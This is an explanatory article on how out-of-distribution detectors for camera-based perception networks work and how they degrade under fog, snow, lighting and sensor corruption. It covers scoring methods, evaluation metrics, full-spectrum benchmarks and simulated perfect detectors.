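# How out-of-distribution detectors degrade under weather, lighting and sensor corruption

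## What out-of-distribution detectors do and three ways they fail in bad weather

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from a neural network's training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers attach these detectors mostly to perception networks, which use camera images to locate things such as pedestrians or the start of a runway. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, which in practice usually means it comes from the matching test set. For outdoor cameras, many out-of-distribution inputs are images affected by weather.

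A perception network needs an out-of-distribution detector because it cannot reject an input on its own. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels to any image, often with high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network that classifies handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

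Traditional safety engineering deals with such risks by writing down a property and checking it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not hit people. A monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance that a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. No check this simple works for a car in traffic, because the laser cannot tell a pedestrian from another vehicle, and a car that stopped for every sensed object would be of little use. Only the network can identify the pedestrian from the pixels, so the monitor has to check the network itself. Rules about the network's internal values do not help much, because a safety engineer cannot interpret the activation of a neuron (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical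 Machine Learning*). An OOD detector does not need such rules because it derives its description of normal inputs from the training data.

### How detectors compute a score

The simplest detectors use the network's own confidence. A classifier's final layer outputs one real number per class, the logits f₁ to f_K. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results add up to one, like probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these probabilities as the score, and a lower score makes the input more suspect. The noise experiment shows that the score means little on its own, but it can still rank inputs usefully because familiar images tend to score higher.

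Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax probability with a quantity called the energy:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

Here T is a constant called the temperature, and familiar inputs have low energy. The energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Liu and colleagues compared a photograph from the training domain with a picture of a house number. The largest softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, too close to be useful, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

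A second family measures distance in feature space. Before a network produces its logits it computes a long vector of intermediate values, the features φ(x), and images that the network treats as similar lie close together there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, and scored an input by

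M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a higher score means a more familiar image. The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a step of the same length count for more in directions where the training images vary less.

The method assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this statistically on a trained network, and the features failed the test. Their own detector, which assumes no particular shape, scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. They used k = 50 in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

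Density models go further and fit a whole probability distribution to the training data. An input with low probability density counts as abnormal. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, fitted, among other models, a mixture of K Gaussians to feature vectors f:

log p(f) = log Σₖ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ)

The weights πₖ add up to one, and each component has its own mean and covariance. The paper also uses normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that map the data onto a standard normal distribution, where the density is easy to compute.

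Density models that work on raw images can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than the kind they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of density model on CIFAR-10, which contains images of dogs, trucks, horses and the like. The models gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) suggests that this happens in flows because simpler images get higher likelihood. Fog removes fine detail, so a density model over raw pixels might well rate a foggy street as more normal than a clear one, but this is an extrapolation from the house-number result and needs its own test. Keser and colleagues avoid raw pixels by fitting their densities to the features of large pre-trained image networks, although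 a feature density is only as good as the features.

The last family relies on reconstruction. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Its designers train it on normal images only, in the hope that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The usual score is the mean squared difference between the n pixel values xᵢ of the original and the rebuilt values x̂ᵢ:

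e(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

SelfOracle, the monitor for self-driving cars in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), computes such an error for every camera frame. It smooths the errors over time before comparing them with its threshold, because a single odd frame would otherwise set off an alarm despite having little effect on the driving.

Some of these scores rise for unfamiliar inputs and others fall, but the direction is a convention. From here on, a higher score means a more abnormal input.

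### Covariate and semantic shift, near and far

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines a covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs, p(x), while the distribution of right answers given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, the right answer for a picture of a car is still "car" when the car is in fog. The paper's examples include a network trained on daytime images and then used at night, rain or fog heavier than the designers planned for, and a camera that has begun to blur. Nearly all weather, lighting and sensor problems are covariate shifts.

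A semantic shift changes the content of the scene. Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing the road in front of a network with no class for dogs, so any class it predicts is wrong. They call this "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for unusual instances of known classes, such as an overturned truck. Hodge and colleagues, like most of the detector literature, also count new classes as semantic shifts.

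Shifts also range from near, where an input differs only slightly from the training data, to far, where it differs greatly. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a grammar tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested whether its confidence could separate newspaper sentences from other writing. Tweets were fairly easy to tell apart from newspaper sentences, but weblogs were much harder because their style is closer to newspaper prose.

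Out-of-distribution detectors measure how much an image differs from the training data, but the people who install them mostly care whether that difference causes errors. A thin haze may change an image very little and still make a distant pedestrian too faint for the model to detect. An odd colour cast over the whole frame may look like nothing in the training set and leave every prediction correct.

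### The threshold, AUROC and FPR95

A detector needs a threshold to turn its score into an alarm. Sun and colleagues say the threshold is usually set on in-distribution data alone, so that a high share of normal inputs, say 95%, passes. This requires no examples of fog, which is useful because a detector is meant to catch conditions nobody collected data for. By construction, the other 5% of normal inputs trigger alarms. That rate is harmless in a benchmark, but a camera that delivers 30 frames a second would trigger an average of 1.5 alarms every second in perfect weather, which is one reason a system like SelfOracle smooths its scores.

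Most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal input as more abnormal than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The newspaper tagger reached 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on weblogs.

The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of abnormal images that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal ones. **It is a miss rate, so lower is better.** The name stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and most readers will take a false positive to be a false alarm, but this literature treats normal images as the positive class. The definition fixes the rate of false alarms on normal images at 5%, so that rate doesn't affect the comparison. Lee and colleagues report the complement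 of FPR95, the share of abnormal images caught. In one of their tests, that share rose from 45.6% with an earlier method to 90.9% with theirs, so FPR95 fell from 54.4% to 9.1%.

Changing the detector can improve FPR95 while making AUROC worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy on a CIFAR-10 network and tested it against pictures of textures, FPR95 improved from 59% to 53%, but AUROC worsened from 0.885 to 0.852. A detector's performance can also vary widely between test sets. Sun and colleagues ran the Mahalanobis detector on a single CIFAR-10 network and found an FPR95 of 9% against house numbers and 84% against photographs of places. Their nearest-neighbour detector varied less on the same network, with 28% and 48%. A good score against one kind of abnormal image is therefore weak evidence about another kind, and none of the test sets in that comparison contained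 weather as such.

### Three failures

Strictly, a miss occurs when the detector raises no alarm on an input that the monitored network gets wrong. A false alarm occurs when it flags an input that the network handles correctly. Bad weather can cause either, and it can also make something else in the scene harder to detect.

A detector can miss weather that harms predictions. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal frames has to allow for the ordinary spread of scores, so it will also accept most frames in which weather shifts the score by less than that spread, even if the predictions are badly affected. A closely similar case has occurred on public roads. Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, relies on cameras alone and includes a "degradation detection system" meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway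 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not describe that system as a statistical OOD detector, but it does much the same job. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to describe which reduced-visibility conditions, if any, the system cannot recognise.

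A detector can raise an alarm in harmless weather. In SelfOracle, an alarm starts a routine that brings the car to a safe state. If the trigger was drizzle that the driving network can handle, the car abandons its journey unnecessarily, and in a wet climate this will happen often. A driver who gets such warnings every week will probably stop heeding them.

The third failure is that the detector can no longer tell new objects from known ones. Suppose the network has no class for dogs, and in clear weather the detector catches a dog because it gets a high score while cars and cyclists get low ones. Fog blurs the outlines of all three, the network becomes less sure of the cars and cyclists, and their scores rise to the dog's level. The detector may then flag everything or, if someone has raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, nothing.

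### Three ways to label a foggy image

Before running any tests, researchers must decide how a detector should respond to a foggy photograph of a familiar street with no new objects in it. Their choice strongly affects whether they report the first failure, the second, or a success.

Some researchers count the image as **always abnormal**. Keser and colleagues take their normal images from Cityscapes, a set of city street photographs, and count a fogged copy of the set as out-of-distribution, however well a network handles it. The detector is then wrong whenever it fails to flag a foggy image. This rule suits a designer who wants to know whenever a vehicle leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. Hodge and colleagues note that no one can assume the safety guarantees still hold outside that domain.

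Others count a foggy street image that contains only known classes as **always normal**, because a good network ought to recognise those classes through some fog and an alarm would throw away a right answer. Under this rule, which benchmark designers call full-spectrum evaluation, only new classes count as abnormal, and every alarm on a merely foggy image is an error.

The third rule counts the image as **abnormal only if the network errs on it**. Dario and colleagues call such inputs out-of-model-scope and credit the idea to earlier work by Guérin and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, reason that out-of-distribution data are not always dangerous and in-distribution data are not always safe. This rule comes closest to what an operator wants to know, but it also takes the most work. Someone has to know the right answer for each foggy image and decide whether, for example,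 finding seven of eight pedestrians counts as an error. The labels also apply only to the network they were made for, so a better network needs new ones.

A hypothetical detector shows how much the three verdicts can differ. Suppose its scores on clear-weather frames follow a standard normal distribution and its threshold is 1.645, so it flags 5% of clear frames. Light fog raises the mean score by 0.5 without changing the spread. The detector then flags 12.6% of foggy frames, which is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − 0.5 = 1.145. The AUROC between foggy and clear frames is Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 0.64, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If dense fog raises the mean by 3 instead, the detector flags 91% of foggy frames and the AUROC is 0.98.

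The 12.6% means that the detector raises an alarm on 126 of every 1,000 frames in light fog. Which of its responses are errors depends on whether the network copes with light fog, even though the detector's scores are the same either way. If the network copes, all 126 alarms are false, two and a half times as many as in clear weather. If it fails, the 126 alarms are correct and the detector has missed the other 874 failures.

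| How the study labels foggy frames | Errors per 1,000 frames, light fog | Errors per 1,000 frames, dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Always abnormal | 874 silences | 88 silences |
| Always normal | 126 alarms | 912 alarms |
| By network error; network copes with light fog, fails in dense | 126 alarms | 88 silences |
| By network error; network fails in both | 874 silences | 88 silences |
| By network error; network copes with both | 126 alarms | 912 alarms |

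In dense fog the detector does very well under the first rule and very badly under the second. Real networks usually fall between the extremes in the table. Suppose the network errs on 200 of the 1,000 light-fog frames and the detector's score is unrelated to which ones. Then about 25 of the 126 alarms are for real errors, about 101 are false, and the detector misses about 175 errors. A detector that is good at predicting failure would have to do better than this, but an AUROC computed between foggy and clear frames doesn't measure whether it does.

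The invented numbers are simple but plausible. They include an FPR95 of 0.87 in light fog and 0.09 in dense fog. Keser and colleagues measured 0.67 in light artificial fog and 0.21 in dense fog with one of their detectors, a normalizing flow on the features of the image network CLIP.

In the same example, suppose clear frames containing a dog have a mean score of 3, so the detector catches 91% of them. Dense fog also gives empty streets a mean score of 3, so the detector can distinguish a dog in clear weather from an empty street in fog no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). The operator could raise the threshold to 4.645 to bring false alarms on empty foggy streets back down to 5%, but the detector would then miss 95% of dogs in clear weather.

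## Object-recognition benchmarks with corrupted images

Most large comparisons of out-of-distribution detectors use classifiers that name the main object in a photograph. They don't cover driving or landings, but they run dozens of detectors through the same test, and since 2022 some have included artificial fog and snow. Most of these newer tests use full-spectrum evaluation, which counts a foggy picture of a known class as normal. Nearly every detector does much worse on these tests.

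### What ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C contain

ImageNet is a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built ImageNet-C from it for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Their program damages ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
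| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, which makes 75 combinations. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions and severities to the small CIFAR-10 images. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with 19 corruptions. The four extra ones are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, colour saturation and spatter, which imitates water or mud on the lens.

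To make fog, the program draws a cloudy grey pattern p with a fractal algorithm and mixes it into the photograph x. If the brightest pixel in the photograph has the value 1, the foggy image is

x′ = (x + c·p) / (1 + c)

In ImageNet-C's fog corruption, the constant c rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5, so the photograph's share of the mixture falls from 40% to 25%. Even the lightest fog is therefore fairly thick. For snow, the program scatters random flakes, blurs them into streaks and lays them over a paler copy of the photograph. For frost, it overlays pictures of ice crystals. The brightness corruption makes the whole image lighter.

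Real fog depends on distance. A standard physical model of the colour that reaches the camera is

I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

where J is the object's colour in clear air, A the colour of the fog, β its density and d the distance to the object. ImageNet photographs come without distances, so the program has to leave d out, and a truck in the foreground fades about as much as a person far behind it. On a road, the distant person is the one the camera loses first. The 15 types also include no rain, no night and no glare, and each picture suffers only one corruption at a time. Snow may fall in front of a summer lawn. Results on these images say something about how a detector responds to lost contrast and visual clutter, and rather less about how it would respond to weather on a real street.

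### Counting corrupted images as normal

Until 2022, benchmark designers usually left out corrupted images or counted them as abnormal. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) objected that this defeats the aim of training classifiers that generalise. They proposed full-spectrum evaluation and built three benchmarks for it, using digits, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

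The object benchmark uses a network trained on CIFAR-10. The normal images come from the CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-10-C, and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The near new classes come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain similar small photographs of other things. On these sets, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.72, the Mahalanobis detector 0.73 and energy 0.66. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, later tested the same detectors on the same new classes, but with only clean CIFAR-10 images as normal, and measured 0.88, 0.84 and 0.88 respectively. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their networks separately, but the gaps are large.

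Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to detectors relying too heavily on appearance. Such a detector may score a corrupted CIFAR-10 image of a truck as more anomalous than a clean image of an object class absent from the network's training data.

### A score built from low-level statistics

Their best evidence for this explanation is a score that contains almost no information about what the picture shows. The first layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter c produces a map z_c of H × W responses. Yang and colleagues kept only the mean and the standard deviation of each map:

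μ_c = (1/HW) Σ z_c(h, w)

σ_c = √[(1/HW) Σ (z_c(h, w) − μ_c)²]

Both sums run over all positions (h, w). The team fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the means and deviations from the training images and treated a low density as a sign of an abnormal input. Shuffling the positions within every map would not change the means or deviations, so the score cannot depend on the shape of anything larger than the few pixels one filter covers.

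In the classic form of the digits benchmark, only clean handwritten digits from MNIST count as normal. On its far-shift test, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.9996 and an FPR95 of 0.00% over textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and photographs of places. Softmax confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.988. A detector can evidently rank first on this test without recognising digits.

The full-spectrum version adds digits from two other sources to the normal images, including street photos of house numbers. With these added, the low-level score on its own fell to 0.73 for far new classes and 0.70 for near ones. Softmax confidence fell further, to 0.55 and 0.36.

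The near-perfect result covers only MNIST, whose white digits on black backgrounds look unlike anything else in the test. Ordinary photographs differ less from one another, so the same score would probably do worse on them. Still, the experiment shows that a high far-shift AUROC can come entirely from sensitivity to appearance, which is a drawback in fog. Edge-detecting filters respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, and ImageNet-C's fog shrinks those differences to roughly 40% of their original size at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5, at least where the fog pattern varies slowly. The deviations σ_c of these filters shrink too, so a familiar scene ends up with statistics that no training image had.

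### ImageNet results with and without shifted images

Zhang and colleagues took full-spectrum evaluation to ImageNet. Their clean test uses 45,000 ImageNet photographs as normal images. The full-spectrum test adds 50,000 more from known classes:

- 10,000 images drawn evenly from the 75 combinations in ImageNet-C
- 30,000 from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as illustrations, sculptures and the like
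- 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of ordinary photographs

Both tests use the same new classes. With 1,000 known classes, it is hard to say which new ones are "near" in meaning, so the team sorted the test sets by how difficult they are for detectors. SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets of objects outside the 1,000 classes, count as near. Plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied set called OpenImage-O count as far.

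The near-shift AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10%. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports results on each test set for over 20 detectors, all attached to the same standard ResNet-50 classifier. The table averages the results for some of these detectors over the near and far sets.

| Detector | Near, clean | Near, full-spectrum | Far, clean | Far, full-spectrum |
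|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| ReAct | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| GradNorm | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| RAS | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy. GradNorm uses the size of the gradient of the gap between the network's prediction and a uniform one. RAS, the new method from 2026, sorts each image's feature values by size and replaces them with the average sorted values of the training images. RAS does slightly better than plain energy on clean near classes, but almost none of that advantage remains in the full-spectrum test.

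The losses vary by detector and by test set. GradNorm loses 0.10 on near classes and 0.07 on far ones, while the nearest-neighbour detector loses 0.19 and 0.14. The Mahalanobis detector falls only from 0.90 to 0.86 on textures, but on SSB-hard it falls from 0.49, already no better than guessing, to 0.39.

The threshold also has to rise to let the odd-looking pictures through, and the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 on iNaturalist went from 41% to 62%.

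These figures actually understate how the detectors treat shifted images, because nearly half of the normal set is still clean. An AUROC against a mixed normal set is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their size. The result for the 50,000 shifted images alone therefore follows from the table. For the nearest-neighbour detector on near classes it is

(95 × 0.518 − 45 × 0.711) / 50 ≈ 0.34

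The same calculation gives 0.39 for energy and 0.47 for softmax confidence. All three values are below 0.5, so these detectors tend to score a shifted image of a known class as more abnormal than a clean image of a new class.

Only about 670 of the 95,000 normal images (0.7%) contain fog, though, so the table is not a result about weather. The benchmark's smaller version, with 200 classes, has an even larger share of artwork, because it keeps all of ImageNet-R but only the matching classes, about a fifth, from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2. In that version, softmax confidence falls from 0.83 to 0.54 on near classes, probably mostly because of the drawings.

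The ranking of detectors also changes in the smaller version. Gram, which detects unusual correlations between feature maps, scores only 0.68 on clean near classes, well behind softmax confidence, but it ranks first on near classes in the full-spectrum test with 0.61.

### ImageNet-OOD: corrupted pictures against new classes

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested ImageNet-C separately from the artwork. They first built a new test set of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Most such sets come from a different source than ImageNet, so their pictures differ in style as well as content, and a detector can score well by responding to the style. To avoid this, the team selected 31,807 images in 637 other classes by hand from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 classes come. They excluded classes that people cannot reliably tell from a known one, such as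 the viola, which looks like a violin.

Softmax confidence separated these new classes from clean ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.80, averaged over 13 networks, and no newer detector beat it by as much as 0.01. On OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, the best newer detector beat it by 0.055. Some of the progress on older test sets thus seems to have come from better detection of where a picture came from.

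When ImageNet-C images replaced the clean photographs, AUROC fell to 0.56 for softmax confidence, 0.52 for energy, 0.44 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.40 for the nearest-neighbour detector. A score of 0.40 means that the detector rates a corrupted known object as more abnormal than an unknown object 60% of the time.

Energy and ReAct separated ImageNet-R's restyled images from ordinary photographs more easily than they separated the new classes, even when Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared groups of images at similar distances from the training data. The team measured each image's distance to its closest ImageNet photograph, using the features of a separate network trained on other pictures without labels. The result suggests that the detectors do not flag covariate-shifted images more readily just because those images lie further from the training data, which would be correct behaviour.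 The team did not repeat the check with ImageNet-C, so applying the result to fog is an inference by analogy.

A single photograph of an ostrich shows the effect. Softmax confidence, energy and ReAct all rated the original as more normal than 99% of the new-class images. After the researchers zoomed in a little, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. Softmax confidence still rated the photograph as more normal than 95% of the new-class images, but the figure fell to 84% for energy and 61% for ReAct.

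The last check used networks with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned which images are familiar, so any detector attached to it should score 0.5, the chance level, on everything. The detectors did so on the new classes, but they confidently flagged severely blurred images as abnormal and accepted severely noisy ones as normal. Part of a detector's response to a corruption therefore comes from the arithmetic of the network and the score rather than from training. The check covered only blur and noise, so it doesn't show whether detectors on an untrained network would flag foggy images or accept them.

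### Detectors built on CLIP

CLIP learned from a very large collection of captioned images, and that variety might make it less sensitive to corruption. Detectors built on CLIP compare an image with the names of the known classes, and some also compare it with words or learned prompts that represent unknown things. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP clearly helped detect new classes far from the known ones in both the clean and full-spectrum tests, but results for new classes close to the known ones were mixed.

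*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test. It splits ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 new ones and divides similar classes between the two groups, so that the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees is new. The full-spectrum version, ImageNet-FS-X, applies the same split to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. Both known and new classes therefore appear in corrupted form, and a detector gains nothing by flagging corruption in general.

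All nine CLIP-based detectors in the study scored 0.04 to 0.07 lower on the full-spectrum version. The best, NegPrompt, fell from 0.81 to 0.75. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions.

These losses are modest overall but larger on corrupted images, which make up only about a tenth of the normal images in ImageNet-FS-X. When Noda and colleagues scored each source separately, every detector did worst on ImageNet-C, the source of the corrupted images, with an AUROC more than 20% below its result on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The detectors did better on ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and sculptures. Noda and colleagues did not report ImageNet-C results by corruption type, so results for fog and snow could be better or worse than this average.

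### Should a detector reject a corrupted image?

These results count against the detectors only if a corrupted image of a known class should be treated as normal. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why it should. A person sorting dogs from cars would not label a blurry dog as unknown, and flagging the image can discard a correct classification.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the classifier often gets the shifted images wrong. ResNet-50 classified 76% of the clean photographs correctly and 54% of the full normal set, so its accuracy on the 50,000 shifted images was about 35%. Rejecting shifted images at random would discard nearly two wrong answers for every right one. Many of the alarms that full-spectrum evaluation counts as errors must therefore have been useful warnings that the classifier was wrong.

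Viviers and colleagues adopt the opposite rule and count every corrupted image as abnormal, partly because in some specialised imaging systems a change in image statistics can mean that the system has failed. This rule does not make the detectors look uniformly good either. One of those they tested uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds noise to a picture, lets the network clean it up, and measures how far the result differs from the original. On CIFAR-10-C, one version of this detector gave the following AUROCs:

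| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Frost | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Snow | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The detector catches dense fog but fails to detect snow at any severity. Viviers and colleagues argue that only the average over all corruptions is truly relevant, since it is usually impossible to predict which one will occur, but snow is predictable for an outdoor camera in a cold country. The average here is 0.63, which describes neither the fog result nor the snow result.

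Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also rescored their comparison of ImageNet-C and new classes by the classifier's errors, while still counting every new-class image as abnormal. The next set of experiments applies the same rule to individual corruptions. The score for softmax confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.81, and the score for energy rose from 0.52 to 0.76. The objection therefore explains much of their apparent weakness, which came from alarms on images that the classifier misnamed. It explains little for the two distance-based detectors. The Mahalanobis detector rose only to 0.57 and the nearest-neighbour detector to 0.52, so their alarms on these images had little to do with whether the classifier was right.

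The full-spectrum figures are still somewhat useful to an operator who wants an alarm whenever there is fog. Suppose a vehicle should slow down when its camera has poor visibility and stop when an object appears that its network has no class for. The detector gives one score for both situations. An AUROC of 0.52 between corrupted known objects and clean new ones means that the energy score barely helps the vehicle choose between slowing and stopping. The vehicle would need a separate measure of visibility, and it would still have to detect the new object in the fog. ImageNet-FS-X comes closest to testing that because it corrupts both known and new classes, and all nine CLIP-based detectors performed worst on those images.

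## A perfect detector tested against brightness, blur and pixelation

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss some of a network's errors and discard many of its correct answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by simulating such a detector. They knew which benchmark images were normal and which were shifted, so they could flag every shifted image and accept every normal one. They then compared the flagged images with the images the network got wrong. Because the simulated detector makes no errors, any mismatch must come from the goal of detecting shifted data.

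### Defining the model's scope

Let f(x) be the network's answer for an image x and Ω(x) the right answer. The scope of the network is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An ideal monitor raises an alarm on exactly the inputs outside D_f, so each network needs its own monitor. An ideal out-of-distribution detector depends only on the training data, so it would be the same for every network trained on that data, regardless of how well the network performs.

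The two ideals differ on shifted images that the network classifies correctly, such as a slightly overexposed cat, and on ordinary test images that it misclassifies. If the shift consists of new classes, they differ only on the misclassified ordinary images, because the network misclassifies every image from a new class.

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. A photograph that grows gradually brighter has no obvious point at which it becomes out-of-distribution. It is usually much clearer whether the network's answer is right, and this is easy to check in a benchmark because a brightened picture of a cat keeps the label "cat". Even the label becomes doubtful if the image is altered enough, and the paper shows one dog so washed out that it is fair to ask whether the picture still shows a dog.

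In later work, Dario and colleagues repeat the conclusion that out-of-distribution detection is at best a rough proxy for finding errors. *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) likewise starts from the need to reject any input a given model handles badly, whether the cause is a new style or a new class.

### Results on 27 shifted test sets

The experiment used three sets of normal images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN. The team paired each with nine shifted sets:

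- three sets of new classes, taken from other image collections
- three corrupted copies of the normal test images, with the brightness raised by a factor of 3, a blur of radius 2, or pixelation at half resolution
- three copies with adversarial attacks, which are small changes that someone computes on purpose to make the network fail

This gives 27 shifted sets, or 54 scenarios across two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet. None of the corruptions simulates weather, though strong brightening resembles overexposure and blur resembles an out-of-focus lens.

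The team measured recall, the share of the network's errors that the detector flags, and precision, the share of its alarms that fall on errors. Against new classes, the perfect detector's precision was always 1, but its median recall across scenarios was below 0.93. Recall was even lower for corruptions and attacks, and precision was much lower because the network still classified many of the altered images correctly.

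The perfect detector's recall for new classes depends only on the network's accuracy on normal images and on the mix of images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same datasets and shifts, gives DenseNet's accuracy as 93% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on CIFAR-100. With 1,000 normal and 1,000 new-class images, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 70 of the normal images and all 1,000 new-class images. The detector catches 1,000 of these 1,070 errors, or 93%. The CIFAR-100 network misclassifies 270 normal images, so the detector catches 1,000 of 1,270 errors, or 79%.

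### A worked example with brightened images

Guérin and colleagues reported that a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. The table below is calculated from these accuracies and does not appear in the paper. It assumes a test with 1,000 original and 1,000 brightened images, in which the perfect detector flags every brightened image and no originals.

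| Brightness factor | Errors on originals (all missed) | Errors on brightened images (all caught) | Share of errors caught | False alarms among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 196 | 76% | 804 |
| 3 | 63 | 448 | 88% | 552 |
| 4 | 63 | 621 | 91% | 379 |

At the mildest level, the network makes 259 errors. The detector catches 196 of them, and four out of five of its alarms are false. At the strongest level, it catches 621 of 684 errors, and 379 of its 1,000 alarms are false.

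The detector does exactly the same thing in every row. Its figures improve down the table only because the network gets worse. If e₀ is the error rate on the originals and e₁ the error rate on the brightened images, then with equal numbers of both

recall = e₁ / (e₀ + e₁) and precision = e₁

If the network were as accurate on brightened images as on the originals, e₁ would equal e₀, which is 0.063. The perfect detector would then flag half of the images and catch half of the errors, the same as flagging images by coin toss.

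The equal split also inflates the share of errors the detector catches. Suppose only 100 images in 1,000 are brightened, which may be closer to how often unusual light occurs in use. The network then makes about 57 errors on the 900 originals. At factor 2 it makes about 20 more on the brightened images, so the detector catches only 26% of all errors. At factor 4 it catches 52%. Precision stays the same because every alarm is still on a brightened image.

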